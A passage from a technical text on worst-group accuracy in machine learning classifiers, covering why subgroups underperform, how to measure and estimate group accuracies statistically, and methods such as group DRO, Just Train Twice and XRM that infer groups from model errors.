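Rarity can lower a classifier's accuracy on a subclass even without a spurious attribute. Sohoni and colleagues took a standard set of handwritten digits, removed 95% of the eights, and trained a network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. With ordinary training, accuracy was over 98% overall and 93.9% on the worst digit. With group DRO and the true digit labels, accuracy on the worst digit rose to 96.8%. The network had trained on few eights, and no particular colour or background was associated with them.

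Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had run a similar test on CIFAR-100. With all the training images, accuracy was 78% on dolphins, compared with 69% on marine mammals as a whole. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell to 64%. The test images were the same, so the drop wasn't caused by harder images.

Inherent hardness, the remaining cause, is a property of the task. Sohoni and colleagues define it as the lowest worst-subclass error that any model could reach:

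$$h = \min_{f}\ \max_{c}\ P\big(f(x) \ne y \mid z = c\big).$$

Some subclasses look so much like members of another class that no classifier can separate them reliably. Any trained model's error on a subclass is an upper limit on $h$, the lowest error a classifier could achieve on it. In the digit task, group DRO misclassified 3.2% of the examples of the worst digit, so $h$ is at most 3.2%, and at least 2.9 points of the 6.1% error under ordinary training were avoidable.

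Their example of a hard subclass comes from ISIC, a dataset of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. The subclass consists of the benign lesions that clinicians couldn't diagnose without a biopsy. It isn't rare, since it makes up about 23% of the benign lesions. A network with ordinary training had an AUC of 0.957 overall but 0.875 on this subclass. Group DRO had helped with the eights, but here it left the subclass AUC at 0.875, even with the true subclass labels.

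That doesn't prove the subclass is hard, because a better model might still do better. Clinicians needed a biopsy, which is separate evidence that the photograph lacked some of the necessary information. Nearly half the benign images also contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. The biopsied lesions have no patch, which probably explains part of the drop from 0.957.

Rarity and a spurious attribute can also act together, as in a small example from Sohoni and colleagues. Each image is a point $(x_1, x_2)$. Most of the positive class lies close to $(4, 4)$, and a rare part lies close to $(-4, 2)$. Most of the negative class lies close to $(-4, -4)$, and a rare part lies close to $(4, -2)$. The sign of $x_2$ always gives the class. As the rare parts shrink, ordinary training with a limit on the size of the weights approaches the score $x_1 + x_2$. This is 8 for the common positives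 but $-2$ for the rare ones, so the classifier gets the rare ones wrong. Group DRO approaches a multiple of $-x_1 + 4x_2$, which is 12 for both. The first coordinate is a spurious attribute, since its sign usually agrees with the class, but Sohoni and colleagues present the example as a case of imbalance. Their use of "imbalance" therefore covers both reliance on a spurious attribute and plain rarity.

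Besides these three causes, wrong training labels can lower accuracy on a subclass. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the mountain training images in CIFAR-100, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

### A taxonomy of subpopulation shifts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, classify the ways in which the mix of subgroups can differ between training and test data. They describe each input by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and its attributes $a$, and use Bayes' rule to write

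$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The leftmost factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same between training and test. The middle factor is the evidence from the attributes, and the last is how common the class is. Skews in these two factors give four basic shifts:

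| Shift | Condition in the training data | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | Waterbirds usually have water behind them |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | Few MultiNLI sentences contain a negation word |
| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$ | Few people in CelebA are blond |
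| Attribute generalisation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$, though $a$ occurs in the test data | Some groups in NICO++, a set of photographs in varied settings, have no training images |

One dataset can have several shifts at once. Yang and colleagues list the first three for Waterbirds. For MultiNLI they list only attribute imbalance, although Sagawa and colleagues had chosen negation as the attribute because it correlates with the contradiction class.

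Reliance on the chest drain is a case of spurious correlation. Rarity is attribute imbalance if an attribute value is rare, class imbalance if a whole class is rare, and attribute generalisation in the extreme case of no examples. The missing eights are closest to attribute imbalance but do not fit it exactly. Being an eight puts an image in its class, so it is a core feature, and removing eights changes $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)$, which is assumed fixed in the taxonomy.

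The taxonomy doesn't include inherent hardness, because hardness isn't a shift. If a lesion's appearance is equally likely in both classes, the leftmost factor equals 1 and the core features provide no evidence about the class, even if the training and test data have the same mix of lesions.

The distinctions matter for choosing a remedy. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, without attribute labels for training or validation. The methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, did little for attribute imbalance, and didn't help with attribute generalisation.

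### Why a low score doesn't identify the cause

It is tempting to go straight from a low worst-group score to the conclusion that the model uses a spurious attribute. The argument against this has three premises:

1. A group's accuracy depends only on the model's predictions and the labels, whatever features the model used.
2. Reliance on a spurious attribute can make that accuracy low, as with the chest drain.
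3. Rarity and hardness can also make it low, even if the model uses no spurious attribute.

It follows that someone who has only the score can't tell which cause is at work, or whether several are.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built a dataset that supports the third premise. The task is to tell animals from plants, and each class is split into groups by whether the species comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier couldn't identify the region from pretrained representations better than chance, so region was of little use as a shortcut. Group accuracies still had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about half that for Waterbirds.

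Bell and colleagues propose an additional measurement. They train one model normally and another with reweighting by group size, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels of the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

$K$ was 0.22 for animals and plants, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds raised $K$, and replacing the backgrounds with grey lowered it. A high $K$ suggests that hardness isn't the whole explanation, because reweighting can't add information to an image. But it doesn't rule out rarity, because reweighting may also help with a group that is merely small. A low $K$ is ambiguous too, because reweighting can fail in large networks.

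Changing the attribute while keeping the object fixed gives more direct evidence. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of waterbirds on land and is then tested on the same birds pasted onto water. If accuracy rises to 95%, the classifier depends on the background. If it stays at 60%, the errors come from the birds, which may be rare species or hard to recognise. Editing can leave traces that affect the prediction, so the test needs a control in which each bird is pasted onto a different land background. Even a clear result shows only that the classifier uses the background, and calling the background spurious is a judgement about what the label is supposed to mean.

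The construction of Waterbirds already provides some of this evidence. The same kinds of birds appear on both backgrounds, so a network that ignored the background would learn what waterbirds look like from the many on water and recognise them on land as well. The small number of waterbirds on land would then do little harm. In real photographs, groups may differ in more than the spurious feature. Blond men in CelebA, for instance, might have shorter hair than blond women, which might make the colour harder to see.

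When researchers can't edit an attribute convincingly, they can compare cases that are otherwise alike, as Rueckel and colleagues did with pneumothoraces of similar size. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounts for breast density, race and age when comparing mammograms. After this adjustment, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, was still associated with more missed abnormalities. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but density affected the false alarm rate.

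## Measuring accuracy on the worst group

A classifier $f$ has accuracy $A_g = P(f(x) = y \mid g)$ on group $g$, and its worst-group accuracy is $\min_g A_g$. Other ways of combining the group accuracies into one number can give very different impressions of the same classifier. The example below uses invented accuracies for a Waterbirds classifier and the real group shares, rounded.

| Group | Share of training set | Share of test set | Accuracy |
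| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 39% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 39% | 85% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 11% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 11% | 95% |

With $m$ groups and $q_g$ for the share of group $g$, the usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy, training proportions | $\sum_g q_g A_g$ | 97.2% |
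| Average accuracy, test proportions | $\sum_g q_g A_g$ | 88.8% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g A_g$ | 84.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_g A_g$ | 60% |
| Gap between best and worst group | $\max_g A_g - \min_g A_g$ | 39 points |

The two averages differ by more than eight points because the test set contains far more birds on unusual backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on $q_g$, so it stays at 60% in any mixture that includes every group, as long as the distribution of images within each group doesn't change. But the group proportions affect how precisely researchers can measure it. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. A test set of the same size in the training proportions would have about 68, which would give a margin of about 12 points.

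Group-balanced accuracy gives rare groups more weight than the average does, but a gain on one group can hide a loss on another. If accuracy rose by 12 points on landbirds on water, fell by 8 on waterbirds on land, and stayed the same on the other two groups, the balanced figure would rise by a point. The gap is flawed in a different way, because a classifier can close it by getting worse. For example, a classifier that scored 60% on all four groups would have a gap of zero.

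### The worst subpopulation of a given size

All of these measures cover only the groups that somebody has drawn. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. They choose a set of attributes $Z$, such as age or the length of a text, and write $\mu(Z)$ for the model's expected loss at each value of $Z$. A distribution $Q$ counts as a subpopulation if the population is a mixture of $Q$ and something else in which $Q$ has a weight of at least $\alpha$. The worst-case loss over all such subpopulations is

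$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\mu(Z)] = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z) - \eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, which investors use to describe the bad tail of a portfolio. In words, it is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of the population.

For the classifier above, let $Z$ be the group and let the loss be the error rate, in the training proportions. The worst 5% of the population consists of the waterbirds on land (1%, with 40% errors) and the landbirds on water (4%, with 15% errors). Their combined error is

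$$W_{0.05} = \frac{1 \times 40\% + 4 \times 15\%}{5} = 20\%,$$

so the lowest accuracy of any subpopulation of at least 5% is 80%. This is much better than the worst-group accuracy of 60%, because the waterbirds on land are too few to count as a subpopulation by themselves. With $\alpha = 1\%$ the two measures agree. In the test proportions they already agree at 5%, so conditional value at risk, like average accuracy, changes with the mix of groups.

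It does not require a list of groups. The expected loss is at most $W_\alpha$ for any group that is defined by $Z$ and has a share of at least $\alpha$, including groups that combine several attributes. $Z$ can also be continuous, which avoids the arbitrary cutoff needed to divide examples into groups by brightness or object size.

To choose $\alpha$, Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a group that the model has to serve. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the least represented race among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data, so they would take $\alpha = 5\%$. Alternatively, one can fix the largest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which $W_\alpha$ stays within it. If an error rate of up to 10% is acceptable for the bird classifier, the smallest $\alpha$ is 15%, so the error rate is at most 10% on every mixture of the four groups that covers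 at least 15% of the population.

The choice of $Z$ matters at least as much. If $Z$ contains the whole image and its label, the worst 5% of the population can include every error the classifier makes. Errors make up 2.83% of the population here, so $W_{0.05}$ would be about 57%, and most classifiers would score very badly by this standard. A less detailed $Z$ makes the tail average harder to estimate, because each test example gives only one loss, not the expected loss $\mu(Z)$. Li and colleagues therefore fit a second model that predicts the loss from $Z$ on part of the data, compute the tail average on the rest, and correct for the second model's errors.

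### Splitting a group

The earlier point that splitting a group can't raise worst-group accuracy has a short proof. If a group $g$ splits into parts $h$ and $h'$, which hold shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ of it, then

$$A_g = \lambda A_h + (1-\lambda) A_{h'} \ \ge\ \min(A_h, A_{h'}).$$

Every group in the old partition therefore has an accuracy at least as high as that of some group in the new one, so the worst-group accuracy can't rise.

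If half of the waterbirds on land are seabirds, which the classifier labels with 50% accuracy, and the other half are waterfowl, which it labels with 70% accuracy, splitting them lowers the worst-group accuracy from 60% to 50%. Splitting the landbirds on land into bamboo forest and broadleaf forest instead leaves the worst-group accuracy at 60% unless accuracy in one of the forests is lower than that.

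Scores on partitions of different fineness therefore can't be compared directly. A classifier with 70% accuracy on the worst of 64 groups may be better or worse than one with 75% on the worst of four. Anyone who has both classifiers' predictions can easily fix this by recomputing the two scores on the same partition.

### Why the lowest observed accuracy is too low

The inequality above is about true accuracies, but researchers only have observed accuracies from a finite test set. Finer partitions make these noisier because each group has fewer examples, so the group with the lowest observed accuracy tends to be one that scored low by chance.

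Suppose there are ten groups of 50 test examples, and the classifier's true accuracy is 90% on each. The number of correct answers in a group follows a binomial distribution, so the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 0.042.$$

Now approximate this distribution by a normal one. A common rule, which Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, also use, is that this works when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5, and here they are 45 and 5. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the chance that all ten groups land more than $t$ standard deviations below the true value's opposite side, that is, above $0.9 - t\sigma$, is $\Phi(t)^{10}$. This equals one half when $\Phi(t) = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933$, or $t \approx 1.50$, so the median of the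 lowest accuracy is about 83.6%. For the mean, one integrates over the same distribution and gets $t \approx 1.54$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat A_g\big] \approx 0.9 - 1.54 \times 0.042 \approx 83.5\%.$$

An exact binomial calculation gives an expected minimum of 83.1%. Although the classifier is equally good on every group, its reported worst-group accuracy would typically be six or seven points too low. The expected minimum is 87.9% with 500 examples per group, and about 79% with a hundred groups of 50.

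Equal accuracies are the bad case for this bias. When one group is far behind the others, as waterbirds on land are in the invented example, it will almost always have the lowest observed accuracy as well. Its score is then noisy but nearly unbiased. The bias therefore matters most for classifiers that have already become about equally accurate on all groups, and for partitions with many small groups. (Groups inferred by an algorithm have a further problem, because an impure cluster mixes examples on which the classifier does well and badly.)

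Other measures of disparity have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups and computed six measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem to treat speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands, even if the true differences were the same.

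For the variance between group accuracies, the size of the bias has a simple formula. If $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of the observed accuracy of group $g$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_g \sigma_g^2.$$

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. No such formula exists for the minimum, but evaluators can pick the group with the lowest accuracy on half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. The second measurement is an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's accuracy, but it uses fewer examples.

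### Confidence intervals for groups

A confidence interval for each group at least shows how noisy the scores are. The Wilson interval suits accuracies because it behaves sensibly in small groups and near 100%. If a classifier gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ examples right, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

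with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 42 right out of 50, or 84%, it runs from 71.5% to 91.7%. For a classifier that gets 156 of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set right (86.7%), it runs from 80.9% to 90.9%. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that, although a comparison of two models on the same images can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

The bootstrap works for almost any measure. One draws $n$ examples from the group with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It does badly in small groups. If all 50 answers are right, every resample is also perfect and the interval has no width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance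 across intersectional subgroups*, checked bootstrap intervals on hospital data with known true values. The intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have, while intervals based on a variance pooled across all the groups were close to the intended coverage.

Bootstrapping the minimum itself is riskier. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) does this for clinical models, taking the worst group in each of 1,000 resamples. Resampling adds more sampling noise to data that is already noisy. In the example with ten equal groups, the variance of each accuracy roughly doubles, and the expected minimum in a resample is about 81%, even further from the true 90% than the original estimate.

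Lum and colleagues measured how much the extra noise from resampling worsens bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. They simulated 100 groups with 5,000 people in total and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance. "One correction" subtracts the ordinary sampling noise, and "two corrections" also subtracts the resampling noise.

| True accuracies and group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
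| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal accuracies, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracies, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracies, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracies, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. Without the correction, the intervals implied that the share of high earners the model correctly identified differed between racial groups and between age groups. With both corrections, they couldn't rule out that the share was the same across groups.

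Even good intervals mislead when someone looks only at the lowest one. In the example with ten equal groups, there is a 22% chance that the classifier gets 40 or fewer answers right in at least one group, and the Wilson interval for such a group lies entirely below the true 90%. Testing many groups therefore requires a correction for the number of tests. *meval*, a software toolbox for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the significance level divided by the number of tests, the next with the level divided by one fewer, and so on until a comparison fails. With ten equal groups and a level of 5%, the worst group's p-value must be at most 0.005 to count as significant.

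Their toolbox compares each group with people who differ from it in every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25. This limits the number of tests, but it leaves out men under 25 and women 25 or older.

They tested the toolbox on chest X-rays from 1,757 recordings. The model's specificity for "no finding", meaning how often it correctly withheld that label, differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUC did not. The model ranked the X-rays about equally well in each group, but a single decision threshold produced different error rates. Worst-group accuracy can also depend on the threshold. In a two-class task, moving the threshold in favour of one class raises accuracy for the groups within that class, so a group's low score may partly reflect where the threshold is.

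### Minimum group sizes

Another remedy is to leave out groups below a minimum size, which users can set in Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is 90%, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 140 examples from that group.

A limit like this can exclude a large share of the groups. Herlihy and colleagues used hospital data on diabetes patients, grouped by race, age and gender. A sample of 5,000 patients has 2,689 women but only 6 Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of its 32 groups have fewer than 25 patients. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", and either step can hide a failure. Dropping a group can only raise the reported minimum or leave it unchanged. Groups that are rare in the test data are also often rare in the training data, which gives a classifier few examples to learn from.

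The number of examples can also overstate how much information a group contains. In tests of speech recognition, Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they averaged each speaker's errors first, the intervals became substantially wider. Errors on photographs of the same animal, or on several X-rays of one patient, would need to be averaged in the same way.

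### Pooling information across groups

Instead of dropping small groups, one can improve their estimates with data from the others. Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Compute the observed score $Z_a$ of each group $a$, and estimate its sampling variance as $\sigma_a^2 = \sigma^2/n_a$, with one value of $\sigma^2$ for all groups.
2. Describe each group by a list of features $\phi^a$. These include its attribute values, such as "female" or "over 80", an indicator for that exact combination, and averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits.
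3. Fit a linear model to the scores by minimising

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\big)^2 + \lambda \|\theta\|_1.$$

4. Choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and use the model's prediction for each group as the new estimate.

The penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$ favours models that use few features. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimates equal the observed scores, and at a very large $\lambda$ every group gets the same estimate. At values in between, the estimate for a group of six Hispanic women over 80 also uses data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The penalty biases the estimates, which would make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, so Herlihy and colleagues use a special bootstrap.

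Structured regression was tested on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions, which were treated as the whole population. Its estimates of six performance measures were substantially closer to the population values than the observed scores were, with the largest gains in groups of 25 or fewer. James–Stein and empirical Bayes, two older methods that pull every group's estimate towards a common mean, did about as well. Structured regression also produced intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, with coverage close to the intended level. An earlier Bayesian method had even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

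Briscoe and colleagues use a simpler form of pooling. They add $\lambda$ imaginary examples to a small group, distributed like the results for everyone outside it. If the classifier gets $k$ of $n$ examples right in the group and a share $p_{\text{ref}}$ right elsewhere, the smoothed accuracy is

$$\frac{k + \lambda\, p_{\text{ref}}}{n + \lambda}.$$

They tested this on recidivism and income data by repeatedly drawing samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups. The mean squared error fell in every experiment. They recommend a $\lambda$ between 5 and 20 and at least 100 people in the reference group.

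These results are for estimates of group scores in general, but the worst group in a spurious correlation task is not typical. Suppose the test set had only 20 waterbirds on land and the classifier got 12 of them right, which matches its true accuracy of 60%. With $\lambda = 10$ and 97% accuracy elsewhere, smoothing would raise the estimate to 72%. A regression on class and background without a term for their combination would make a similar mistake, because it treats the two effects as additive, while a classifier that relies on the background fails on particular combinations. Fitted to the four accuracies in the first table with equal weights, it would also predict 72% for waterbirds on land. Structured regression includes an indicator for each combination, but the penalty tends to limit the indicator's effect when the group is small. Pooling may therefore reduce false alarms but also make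 the failures that researchers are looking for seem milder.

### Shifts inside a group

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for other mixtures of the groups only if the distribution within each group stays the same. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) writes this assumption as $p(x \mid y, a) = q(x \mid y, a)$, where $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ is the test distribution, and applies it even to combinations of $y$ and $a$ that are missing from the training data.

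Jo, Kim and Chae object in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) that this is least plausible for the groups that matter most. A few dozen training images can't represent all waterbirds on land, so future images from that group are likely to look different. High accuracy on the worst group of the usual test set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do well on those future images.

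Their answer has two parts, a training method and a set of harder tests. The method extends group DRO, which guards against any mixture $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$ of the group distributions. Jo and colleagues also allow each $P_g$ to change into a nearby distribution $Q_g$:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g \ :\ W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \Big\}, \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

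The distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any example's representation may move, and the example's class stays fixed. The limit $\epsilon_g$ is larger for smaller groups. In Waterbirds, it is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's representation by up to $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that increases its loss. It then raises the weight of groups with high loss, as group DRO does, and updates the network on the altered representation.

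Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in three datasets between training and testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated the minority images by 90 degrees at test time. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

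| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Jo and colleagues, original | Jo and colleagues, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO lost almost 30 points, although the groups had the same names as before. The new method still lost 18. Some of the loss may be sampling noise, because blond men with glasses are a small part of an already small group. Repeating the training doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of test images.

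The Waterbirds scores went up under the shift. Jo and colleagues attribute this to three landbird species that the dataset labels as waterbirds, presumably the songbirds mentioned earlier. With corrected labels, the scores on the original task rose to 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for the new method, both higher than under the shift. A few wrong labels had therefore lowered group DRO's worst-group score by 3.5 points, more than the 2.4-point difference between its corrected score and its score on the shifted task.

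A finer partition would reveal some of these failures without a new test set. Researchers can score seabirds and waterfowl separately if the original test set has species labels and enough birds of each kind. A finer partition wouldn't help with the rotated digits, because the original test set has no rotated images.

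## Inferring group membership from a model's errors

A classifier that uses only the background misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, and gets all the other birds right. Its errors are therefore exactly the bias-conflicting images, even if nobody has recorded the backgrounds. Several methods use this idea to infer groups. They train a reference model that is supposed to rely on the spurious attribute, collect the training examples it misclassifies (the error set), and use that set in place of the missing group labels when they train the final model.

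### How pure the error set is

A real reference model follows the background only most of the time. Garg and colleagues derive what this does to the error set in a task with two classes. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples whose spurious attribute $a$ agrees with their class $y$. Suppose the model's prediction matches the attribute with probability $1-\epsilon$, whether the example is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting. The model then misclassifies an aligned example only when it departs from the spurious rule, which has probability $\epsilon$. It misclassifies a conflicting example only when it follows the rule, which has probability $1-\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the conflicting share of the error set is

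$$P(a \ne y \mid \text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid a \ne y)\,P(a \ne y)}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

If there are 1,000 training images, the correlation is 95% and the departure rate is 2%, the model misclassifies 49 of the 50 conflicting images and 19 of the 950 aligned ones. The error set then contains 98% of the minority group, and 49 of its 68 images (72%) belong to that group. The table shows results for different departure rates at this correlation and at a stronger one.

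| Departure rate $\epsilon$ | Conflicting examples caught | Purity at $\rho = 95\%$ | Purity at $\rho = 99.5\%$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 84% | 33% |
| 2% | 98% | 72% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 2% |

Purity falls much faster than the share of minority examples caught, because there are so many aligned examples that even a low error rate on them produces many errors. Aligned examples make up exactly half of the error set when $\epsilon = 1-\rho$, so a rarer minority requires a reference model that follows the spurious rule more strictly.

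The 2% figure is an illustration. In Garg and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, the first-round model had a worst-group accuracy of 18.6%, so it misclassified about 81% of that group.

### Making the reference model rely on the background

*Just Train Twice* uses the errors in the most direct way:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data), and collect the training examples it misclassifies.
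2. Train a second network on a dataset in which each of those examples appears many times and every other example appears once.

The first stage has to stop early because a network that has fitted all its training data makes no errors on it, so the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, the final network did well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it was much shorter or longer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. However, choosing the settings required a validation set with group labels.

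The paper also compares the error set with the true groups, so one can check the formula against its results. The set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The rates reported for the other groups imply that the set held roughly 260 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 70 landbirds on water, 135 waterbirds on water and a handful of landbirds on land. The first two groups, which are the bias-conflicting ones, made up less than half of the set.

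No single departure rate fits these figures. A purity of 46% corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 6%, at which the error set should have contained 94% of the conflicting images, but it contained only about half. One likely reason is that the network had already learned enough about birds to classify most landbirds on water correctly. Another is that waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so a half-trained network may tend to predict "landbird" whatever the background. *Just Train Twice* gives this second explanation for the presence of waterbirds on water in the error set. It gives the same explanation for the blond women in the CelebA error set, who made up about three quarters of that set by the same calculation.

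The impurity in the error set was useful, since removing all waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so accuracy depended much more on the mix of groups than on the particular images.

Nam and colleagues strengthen the reference model's reliance on the spurious attribute instead of stopping it early. They had observed that when this attribute is the easier one to learn, the loss on aligned examples quickly falls to near zero, while the loss on conflicting examples first rises. So they train a deliberately biased network with a loss that favours examples it already gets right. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label, the loss is

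$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual influence on the update, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. If the model starts to rely on the background early in training, that reliance therefore grows.

A second network trains alongside the biased one. Each example's loss in this network has the weight

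$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a waterbird on water a probability of 0.99, and the second network gives it 0.9. The weight is then 0.09. For a waterbird on land with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is 0.81. This method, Learning from Failure, has no fixed error set, only a weight for each example that changes during training. On coloured digits with 99.5% of the training images aligned, it raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the true groups, reached 59.7%.

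The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues make the inferred groups part of the classifier, while most of these methods use them only to train the final model. After one to three epochs, the method splits each class into an "easy" part, which the network classified correctly, and a "hard" part, which it didn't. The network then trains to predict these parts as separate classes, so it has four outputs for Waterbirds. Later rounds can split the parts again, and the method merges any hard part with fewer than 20 training examples back into the easy part from the same split. For a new image, the highest output gives both a class and an inferred group. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without using group labels for training or tuning.

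### Separating memorisation from learning

A network's errors on its own training data miss any conflicting images that it has memorised. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this problem by testing each example on a network that didn't train on it. Their method, cross-risk minimisation or XRM, works as follows:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
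2. During training, have each twin predict the labels of the half it isn't training on. If its most likely class has probability $p$, replace the example's label with that class with probability

$$\frac{p - 1/C}{1 - 1/C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes.

3. Continue training the other twin on the replaced labels.
4. At the end, mark every example that at least one twin misclassifies, judged by the original labels.

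With two classes, a wrong prediction at 90% confidence flips the label with probability 80%, and one at 50% confidence never flips it. Without the flips, the twins would correctly classify about half of the smallest group, even among images they hadn't trained on, and the minority would end up on both sides of the partition. The flips turn one twin's confident mistake into the other's training target, so both come to depend more on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that produce the most flipped labels at the end of training, so this choice doesn't require group labels either.

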